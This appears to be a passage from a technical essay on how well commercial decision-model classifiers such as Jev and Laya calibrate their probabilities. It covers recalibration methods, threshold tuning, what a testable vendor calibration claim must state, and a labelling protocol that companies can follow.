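Fitting the temperature on 50 labels, fewer than one per intent, removed about a third of the calibration error, and the next 350 labels removed almost none. The temperature is a single number, so it takes few labels to fit, and more labels help little once it is right. Some of the remaining 0.058 is the noise that inflates every measured ECE. The rest is probably error that a single temperature can't correct.

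Jev gave the correct intent a probability of 0 in 6.2% of messages, about 76. Rescaling can lower the confidence of the wrong answer, but it can't raise a zero. These messages account for about 30% of all Jev's mistakes in the test. They also make the loss infinite whatever T is, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the tester has to choose a small number to replace the zeros before fitting.

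### One temperature for different kinds of question

The value used to replace zero probabilities can change the best temperature a good deal. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) corrected Laya, the open counterpart to Jev, on 1,065 invented support tickets, hardware reports and similar texts. For questions with twelve options, the best temperature was 4.20 when they replaced zeros with a billionth and 2.25 when they used 0.00005. The calibration error after correction was nearly the same in both cases.

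Most of their test concerned a different problem, which is that Laya's errors ran in opposite directions:

| Questions with | Items | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 options | 681 | 0.633 | 68.7% | 0.75 |
| 12 options | 270 | 0.947 | 72.2% | 4.20 |

Khan and Misri fitted one temperature, 2.43, to all the items, and the pooled ECE rose from 0.073 to 0.173. This temperature flattened the probabilities for the large first group, which needed to be sharper. Separate temperatures for each group brought the pooled ECE down to 0.039. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a study of models with the same design, fits a temperature for each question type and notes that this can't help when one source of that type is overconfident and another underconfident.

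Laya's settings were part of the cause. Laya divides its raw scores by temperatures stored with the model, and the temperature for questions with eleven or more options was 0.1006. The software replaces any value below 0.5 with 0.5, which still doubles these questions' scores, when they needed to be reduced. Nobody outside TypeSafe can check Jev for a mistake like this.

To measure the error fairly, Khan and Misri divided the items into five parts, fitted the corrections on four and tested them on the fifth, then rotated. The table shows how many labelled items per group each method needed before the average error of the groups fell below 65% of its starting value:

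| Method | Numbers fitted | Labels per group | Errors it can repair | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 10 | Probabilities too extreme or not extreme enough | Scores too high or too low at 0.5; opposite errors in different groups |
| Platt | 2 | 20 | The same, and scores too high or too low on average | Errors that don't follow a straight line |
| Isotonic | One per merged group | 80 | Any error that keeps the cases in the right order | Cases in the wrong order |

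With 320 labels per group, Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling, with an average error of 0.046 against 0.078. Isotonic regression had an error of zero on the items used to fit it and 0.074 on held-out items. In the smallest group, it gave all 25 items a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

The same language model wrote both the texts and the "correct" answers in this test, so the label counts are a rough guide at best. Ma (2026), in *I stress-tested Laya, an open decision model, on pharma surveillance*, tried Laya on the more practical tasks of email triage, drug-safety monitoring and classifying real pharmaceutical documents, and calibrated its probabilities in a separate experiment. The notebooks and data behind the figures are public, so a team with its own labelled documents can start from them.

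### When recalibration makes things worse

The broadest comparison of methods, by Manokhin and Grønhaug, predates decision models. They applied five corrections to 21 classifiers on yes-or-no tasks with tabular data (rows and columns) rather than text. The corrections were Platt scaling, isotonic regression, beta calibration, Venn–Abers and Pearsonify. Beta calibration adds a third number to Platt's two so that it can adjust high and low scores differently. Venn–Abers runs isotonic regression twice for each new case, once as if it were positive and once as if it were negative, and combines the results. Pearsonify clearly increased the logarithmic loss.

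| Method | Average change in logarithmic loss | Share of runs where the loss improved |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% |
| Isotonic regression | Slight increase | Not given here |

Platt scaling helped in only about half of the runs, so its average gain comes from a few large improvements. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7% on average but made the logarithmic loss slightly worse, probably because it sometimes returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. When such a prediction is wrong, it can add an unlimited amount to the logarithmic loss but at most 1 to the Brier score.

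Corrections seldom improved the logarithmic loss of the strongest classifiers. That result applies only partly to Jev, because a Jev user gives up no training data to recalibrate. Manokhin and Grønhaug had to take the labelled cases for the correction out of the training data, so each corrected model had learned from fewer cases.

### Corrections on new data

A correction is specific to the cases and labels it was fitted on, just as calibration is specific to those it was measured on. *Beyond Ranking*, a study of how well decision models judge whether a passage answers a search query, tested this. Jev's scores were too high before correction. In the 2021 collection, the TREC assessors found 66% of the passages it scored above 0.9 to be relevant.

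The study fitted Platt scaling on 2,257 judged query-passage pairs from 2019 and applied it unchanged to later collections. On the 2021 data, which also used a new set of documents, Jev's ECE fell from 0.211 to 0.100 and its Brier score from 0.213 to 0.147. Correcting each wording of the question separately also removed most of the effect of wording. Across eight wordings, Jev's Brier scores ranged from 0.196 to 0.322 before correction and were within 0.01 of each other afterwards.

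The 2019 correction gave mixed results on four collections from other fields. Jev's logarithmic loss fell on all four, but its average Brier score rose from 0.197 to 0.214 and its average ECE from 0.175 to 0.206. The worst results were on a collection of covid research. The TREC collections counted passages as relevant only if they contained at least some answer, while the other four also counted passages with the lowest positive grade. A correction that lowers scores to match the stricter definition will lower them too far for the looser one, which may explain part of the increase in Brier score and ECE.

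Other tests also found that recalibration fitted on one set of cases can work less well on another. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) fitted temperatures on its own calibration set and applied them to a separate benchmark, where they improved the scores of several open models but reduced Jev's. When Iqbal and colleagues changed how common each category was, the ECE of temperature-scaled probabilities rose more than that of the raw ones in 31 of 35 combinations of model and dataset. On the two datasets where most models were badly calibrated, the best remedy was nearly always a temperature with an added offset for each category, followed by the base-rate correction. In a milder case, Khan and Misri's separate temperatures halved Laya's average error on randomly held-out items, but reduced it by less than a third on a whole held-out set of texts.

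### When a tuned threshold is enough

Many programs only need to split cases into two groups, so the user can leave the scores alone and use the labels to choose a threshold. If recalibration would change a yes-or-no score of 0.9 to 0.75, a threshold of 0.75 on the corrected scores gives the same two groups as a threshold of 0.9 on the original scores.

Khan and Misri compared the two approaches on Laya, aiming for at most 10% errors among the answers the program accepts:

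| Approach | Items accepted | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, original probabilities | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One threshold, separate temperatures per group | 46.3% | 10.5% |
| Separate thresholds per group, original probabilities | 45.4% | 10.3% |

Nearly all the gain came from treating the groups separately, and separate thresholds worked as well as separate temperatures. Neither approach reliably met the target, so a company that can't tolerate more than 10% errors should set its target below 10%.

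Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, warn against accepting the default threshold of 0.5. If a model gives every failure 0.40 and every success 0.10, a threshold of 0.30 separates them perfectly, while 0.5 misses every failure. They tested six decision models on 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment rentals, which people had marked as passes or failures. They suggest requiring at least 80% precision (the share of flagged logs that really are failures) and 80% recall (the share of failures the model flags), then choosing the qualifying threshold with the highest F1. Models from Perplexity and OpenAI and the larger of two from Liquid could meet both minimums, but Jev could not.

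A hundred logs is a small sample for such a judgment. Even if half were failures, recall would be measured on only 50 cases, and an estimate of 80% would have a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. Husain and Saha recommend choosing the threshold on part of the data and measuring it on the rest, which guards against a threshold that looks good only by chance but doesn't narrow that interval.

A single tuned threshold is not enough when the program uses the probability itself, for example by adding up probabilities to forecast workload, or when costs vary between cases. Suppose checking a payment takes €5 of staff time and prevents the whole loss if the payment is fraudulent. A check is worthwhile when the probability of fraud times the amount exceeds €5, which means a probability above 0.10 for a payment of €50 and above 0.005 for one of €1,000. Since Jev's yes-or-no scores never go below 0.01,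 a program that used them uncorrected would check every payment over €500.

Ranking search results falls between the two cases. The rule in *Beyond Ranking* for how many passages to keep uses the probabilities directly, and recalibration raised Jev's F1 from 0.618 to 0.638. A threshold tuned on the same 2019 labels did almost as well without recalibration.

### Whether the vendor's claim still matters

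A company that acts on probabilities should test them on its own labelled cases whatever the vendor claims, and it can use the same labels to correct them. If 50 labels remove a third of the error, the vendor's claim may matter little. With few labels, recalibrating is also a better use of them than training a classifier. Iqbal and colleagues found that a fine-tuned DeBERTa needed anywhere from at most 100 labels to more than the full training set to overtake Jev, depending on the task. Recalibration can still help after training, as Estienne and colleagues got better probabilities by applying a correction after fine-tuning.

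One objection to recalibrating is that many people choose a decision model because they have no labels. Molas argues that the model's probabilities can't be calibrated for the user for the same reason the model is useful, which is that it works without their data. Without labels, a user can't fit a correction or find out whether one is needed, and will probably copy a threshold such as 0.9 from sample code.

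Recalibration can also take more labelling than the Banking77 test suggests. Decision models make it easy to write many questions, and each may need its own correction. At 50 labels each, 200 questions need 10,000 labels. For a category with a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 50 cases contains no positive case about 60% of the time. Fifty labels are also too few to confirm that a correction worked, because an accuracy of 80% measured on 50 cases is uncertain by about 11 points in either direction.

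A company that keeps asking the same question and has a few hundred recent labels can therefore ignore TypeSafe's calibration claim. Without labels, a company has to rely on that claim, which is only as useful as what TypeSafe discloses about the cases and answers behind it.

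## What a testable calibration claim states

In the launch post, Almeida points readers to claims about Jev that they can easily verify. Anyone can time a call or check the price. Almeida also notes that a single counter-example would disprove the claim that Jev makes no type errors, meaning that it only ever returns the kind of value the user asked for. Refuting a claim of calibration takes a batch of labelled cases, because a single wrong answer can be consistent with good calibration. If Jev gives billing a probability of 0.97 and the ticket belongs to the technical team, that may be one of the three misses per hundred that 0.97 allows. If the claim specifies neither the cases nor the source of the labels, people can dispute any result.

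Two careful tests can then disagree without either being wrong. Deußer and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.046 for Jev on hateful statements about groups, and Iqbal and colleagues measured 0.279 on another public dataset of hate speech. The first test used a yes-or-no question, while the second had Jev choose from a list. The texts and labels also differed.

A company that got the 0.279 would have trouble holding TypeSafe to its claim. TypeSafe could reply that the posts were unusual, the labels were poor, or the question was badly worded, and any of these might be true. Almeida also ties Jev's honest probabilities to "System One tasks", which TypeSafe's documentation describes as judgments that a very knowledgeable person could make in a few seconds, given the right context. These tasks are the closest thing to a reference population in TypeSafe's claim, but nobody can draw a random sample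 from them. When Jev does badly, a defender can always answer that the task needed more thought.

A good result also applies only to the data it was measured on, so Jev's ECE of 0.003 for telling 20 languages apart is little help to a company that sorts refund requests.

### Results that count against the claim anyway

Whether evidence can count against an unqualified claim that Jev is calibrated depends on how one reads the claim. If it means that Jev is calibrated on every population, Molas's argument about base rates is enough to reject it. If it means that Jev is calibrated on some population, it is nearly impossible to refute, because that population could be TypeSafe's own synthetic data. Most buyers will take it to mean that Jev's probabilities are about right on ordinary questions, which tests can contradict.

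When the prompt gives the odds, a difference in population can't explain a wrong probability. A fair die lands on 1 a sixth of the time for every company, so Jev's 82.9% is wrong for all of them. The question also fits TypeSafe's description, since a knowledgeable person can answer it in seconds.

*Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, put 99.7% of its probability on red when asked to complete a sentence about drawing a marble from a bag with 98 blue and 99 red ones. Several models had stable preferences for certain colours and orderings, so the errors were systematic and wouldn't be expected to balance out across prompts. Results like these show that the calibration claim doesn't hold for "all answers". They are weaker evidence about support tickets, since customers don't write the odds into their messages.

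Errors in the same direction across many ordinary datasets are harder to dismiss as the result of population differences alone, which should make Jev overconfident on some datasets and underconfident on others. Jev's mean top-answer probability was above its accuracy on 20 of Deußer and colleagues' 22 Choice datasets. If overconfidence and underconfidence were equally likely, the chance of at least 20 overconfident datasets would be about 1 in 16,500.

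Wrong labels could explain part of this, because they usually make correct answers look like mistakes. If a calibrated model has a mean top-answer probability of 0.95 and 3% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy will be about 92%. That gives an ECE of nearly 0.03, as large as Jev's pooled 0.028. But for label errors alone to produce an ECE above 0.10, more than one label in ten would have to be wrong, and five of the 22 datasets were above 0.10. That error rate is conceivable for the emotion labels, which came from hashtags, but unlikely for all five datasets.

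Bad labels also cannot explain why Jev's three yes-or-no probabilities added up to more than 1 in the test by Li and colleagues, where only one answer could apply. Jev's probabilities of yes were too high on average for the crash reports and the emotions as well. Users therefore have good reason to expect Noul probabilities to be too high for rare categories, whatever TypeSafe means by "calibrated".

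Jev gave the correct banking intent a probability of 0 in about 76 of 1,232 messages, which is less damaging than it looks. Most of the 77 options get a 0 in any message. If 70 do, Jev returned about 86,000 zeros, and fewer than one in a thousand of them went to the correct intent. A probability that small rounds to 0.00, so the zeros are consistent with per-category calibration.

### What the claim has to include

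Each part of a testable claim closes off one of these disputes:

| The claim gives | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The model version | A result for Jev 1.13 passes for a result about 1.14 |
| The question and options, word for word | Jev's accuracy on one ticket-priority rule ranged from 70.8% to 94.6% across wordings |
| The population and the sampling dates | A spam score of 0.90 that is right on a balanced test set is right 15.5% of the time where 2% of email is spam |
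| The reference labels | Jev's ECE for seat belts was 0.012 against the police form and 0.027 against human coders |
| The sample size | On 116 prompts, even a calibrated model can have an ECE of about 0.11 |
| The version of calibration | Top-answer calibration can hold while the billing and technical probabilities are each off by 10 points |
| The measure and its interval | Readers can't compare an ECE with a mean distance from the true probability, or tell an error from noise |
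| Results by group | A pooled ECE of 0.047 hid a median of 0.168 on single benchmarks |

Zhao, Kim and colleagues note in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that calibrating the whole list of probabilities tends to be infeasible when there are several categories. They propose a definition tied to the decisions people will make with the probabilities. A vendor that offers lists of up to 255 options could hardly demonstrate whole-list calibration, so it should state the weaker property it did check.

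For one question, "all answers come with calibrated probabilities" might become the claim below. The question and its four options come from the payout ticket that Jevals recorded on 21 September 2026. The company, test and results are invented for illustration.

> We asked Jev 1.13.0 "Which team should handle this ticket?" with the options billing, technical, account and sales, as described in the appendix. We drew 2,000 tickets at random from all those our support desk received in July and August 2026. Two employees labelled each ticket without seeing Jev's answer, and a third settled disagreements. We tested only top-answer calibration. The mean top-answer probability was 89.7% and the accuracy was 86.4%, so Jev was overconfident by 3.3 points (95% interval 1.9 to 4.7). On the 1,400 tickets where the top-answer probability was at least 90%, it averaged 97%, and 94.0% of Jev's answers were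 correct (92.6% to 95.1%). Jev was overconfident by 10 points on the 500 tickets from business customers (6 to 14) and by 1 point on the other 1,500 (−1 to 3).

This claim is less flattering than the original but much more useful. The company now knows that a score of 0.97 means about 0.94 on its tickets, and that scores for business customers need a separate correction. Anyone with access to the tickets can draw another sample from the same two months and try to disprove the claim.

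A vendor can't test every customer's tickets in advance, but it can test a sample of tasks. Five of the 22 Choice datasets (23%) have an ECE above 0.10. If a new customer's question were like a random pick from such datasets, the chance of an ECE above 0.10 would be between 10% and 43%. That interval is wide, but later tests can check a claim of this kind, and TypeSafe could narrow the interval by adding datasets.

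### What makers of decision models publish

TypeSafe's published comparison of business workflows includes data and reference answers, but it measures accuracy, not calibration. Jevals lists Jev's probabilities as "trained to be calibrated", which describes the aim of the training but not how well it worked.

OpenAI markets its competing product on speed rather than calibration. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) introduces a service that answers questions with a fixed set of answers up to ten times faster than the same model, GPT-6 Luna, does through OpenAI's general interface. The service has the same three question types as Jev and also accepts images. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, asked it whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals and got a probability of 0.0. An output field named "probability" encourages users to take the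 number literally, even without the word "calibrated" beside it.

Husain and Saha tested decision models from Perplexity, Liquid and Cloudflare alongside Jev and OpenAI's, and report that the services flag a case when its score reaches 0.50 unless the user changes the threshold. That default is an implicit claim about calibration, because a threshold of 0.50 gives the fewest mistakes if a score of 0.50 means even odds. It suits a user only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. On the apartment-rental logs, Cloudflare's model and the smaller Liquid model gained more from a tuned threshold than the three best models did. This doesn't prove that their scores are miscalibrated, because Husain and Saha tuned for F1, and the best threshold for F1 is usually below 0.50 even when the scores are calibrated.

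Blooio's *Bloobability* is a classifier that checks customer conversations against rules the user writes. Its product page offers "a calibrated probability" for any rule the user can write down, a claim as broad as TypeSafe's. Blooio also promises a permanent page of measurements for every release, so users can tell which version a result belongs to. In one example, Blooio checks a chat for a late delivery, a damaged item and a refund request. The answers are labelled "pooled_unseen" because Blooio has not measured these three rules individually. Users can see from the label that the evidence comes from other questions, so they know to check. That evidence may be poor for these rules, since pooling can hide large errors.

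### What papers and medical guidelines report

Researchers have their own reporting gaps. Tang and Zheng turned the weaknesses they found in 28 early papers into a 14-item checklist covering baselines, test design, reproducibility and calibration. They scored nine items for the 27 papers that evaluate a model, first deciding whether an item applied and then whether the paper met it. They left the other five unscored because the papers' text didn't allow a reliable judgment. Eight of the 14 items bear on a calibration claim:

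| What a paper should report | Papers that met it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and the date of the run | Not scored |
| Whether the data are real or synthetic, and where the labels come from | Not scored |
| Whether single decisions hold up when the tester repeats, reorders or rewords the request | 17 of 26 (1 unclear) |
| What happens when option names are swapped or made neutral | 1 of 27 |
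| Confidence intervals or significance tests for the headline results | 15 of 27 |
| A calibration measure, if the paper uses the probabilities or calls them calibrated | 13 of 17 (1 unclear) |
| Accuracy among the most confident answers, for each task | Not scored |
| Confidence thresholds that the authors fixed beforehand or fitted on separate data | 7 of 7 (3 unclear) |

The 13 papers met a low standard, since any ECE, Brier score or reliability diagram was enough. Ten of them also gave intervals or tests for their headline results. All seven papers met the threshold item, but it required only fixing the threshold beforehand, so a value of 0.9 copied from sample code would pass. One of the seven, a simulation of routing for coding agents, met the item without measuring calibration.

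Accuracy among the most confident answers would be worth scoring in future. Tang and Zheng cite a study of social-science annotation in which Jev was highly confident on an empathy task but did little better than the base rate. The checklist has no item for the sampling dates or the version of calibration, so a paper could meet every item and still leave both unclear.

Iqbal and colleagues go beyond the checklist. They specified 35 statistical tests before the final runs and disclosed that some earlier checks had already used test data. They also published every list of probabilities, so others can recompute calibration with a different measure. They state that their results apply only to lists of 3 to 22 options that always contain the right answer.

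Medical researchers have had a standard for such reports for years. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 for studies of clinical prediction models, covers almost everything in a testable calibration claim. Authors must give the setting and the dates of data collection, define the outcome, and describe how they assessed it and any steps to keep the assessors from knowing the predictions. They must also explain the sample size, measure calibration, give intervals (including for important patient groups) and describe any recalibration.

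The medical reporting items leave out the wording of the question because a model of heart-attack risk answers one fixed question. Every user of a decision model writes new questions, so a report on Jev needs the medical items plus the full text of the request. A complete report lets readers judge whether the result applies to their own cases, though it doesn't make the model good.

### A protocol for users

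A company can produce this evidence for its own question without waiting for a vendor. Suppose it wants Jev to route tickets automatically and has time to label 600 of them.

1. Settle the wording of the question and the options, then draw the 600 tickets at random from recent months. Tickets that staff happen to remember tend to be the strange ones. If few tickets score near the likely threshold, take extra ones from that range and weight them back to their real share.

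2. Label the tickets before anyone sees a score. A person who has seen "billing 0.97" will tend to agree with it, and the test will then partly measure Jev against itself. Two people should label some of the same tickets, because their disagreements show where the options overlap. In the Jevals example, the customer's payouts fail with an error code. The description of billing includes payouts, and the description of technical includes error messages in the product. The company needs a written rule for such tickets.

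3. Set aside 200 of the labelled tickets and leave them alone until the threshold is final.

4. Run the other 400 through the model exactly as the program will, and save the full responses. Plot a reliability diagram and compare the mean score with the accuracy, overall and for the groups that matter. Saved scores allow the company to try many thresholds without new calls, as Husain and Saha advise.

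5. Recalibrate if the error is larger than chance would explain and large enough to change decisions. With 400 tickets and an accuracy around 90%, the accuracy is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so a gap of 2 points is no reason to act. If the model is 10 points overconfident on one group, that group needs its own correction.

6. Choose the threshold on the 400 tickets, based on what each kind of mistake costs. If no threshold meets the company's minimum requirements, Husain and Saha advise reporting that instead of relaxing them. Then test the threshold once on the 200 tickets set aside. If the program accepts 120 of them and gets 114 right, the observed accuracy is 95%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 90% to 98%. A company that can't live with 90% has to set aside more tickets.

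7. Repeat the check after a new model version, a rewritten question or a change in the customers. Small monthly samples can reveal changes that nobody announced. Suppose staff label 50 of the accepted answers each month and investigate when they find six or more mistakes. If the true accuracy is still 95%, this raises a false alarm in about one month in 26. If accuracy has dropped to 85%, it catches the drop in a given month about 78% of the time.

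When the alarm goes off, the company can resend a few hundred saved requests to find out whether the model or the tickets changed. Jev's answers to identical requests vary a little even without an update. Tang and Zheng cite repeat tests in which about 1% of its decisions changed, and Iqbal and colleagues saw up to 4%. If 10% of the top answers change, TypeSafe has probably updated the model. If hardly any change, the cause is more likely a new mix of tickets or a change in how people label them, and the company needs fresh labels.
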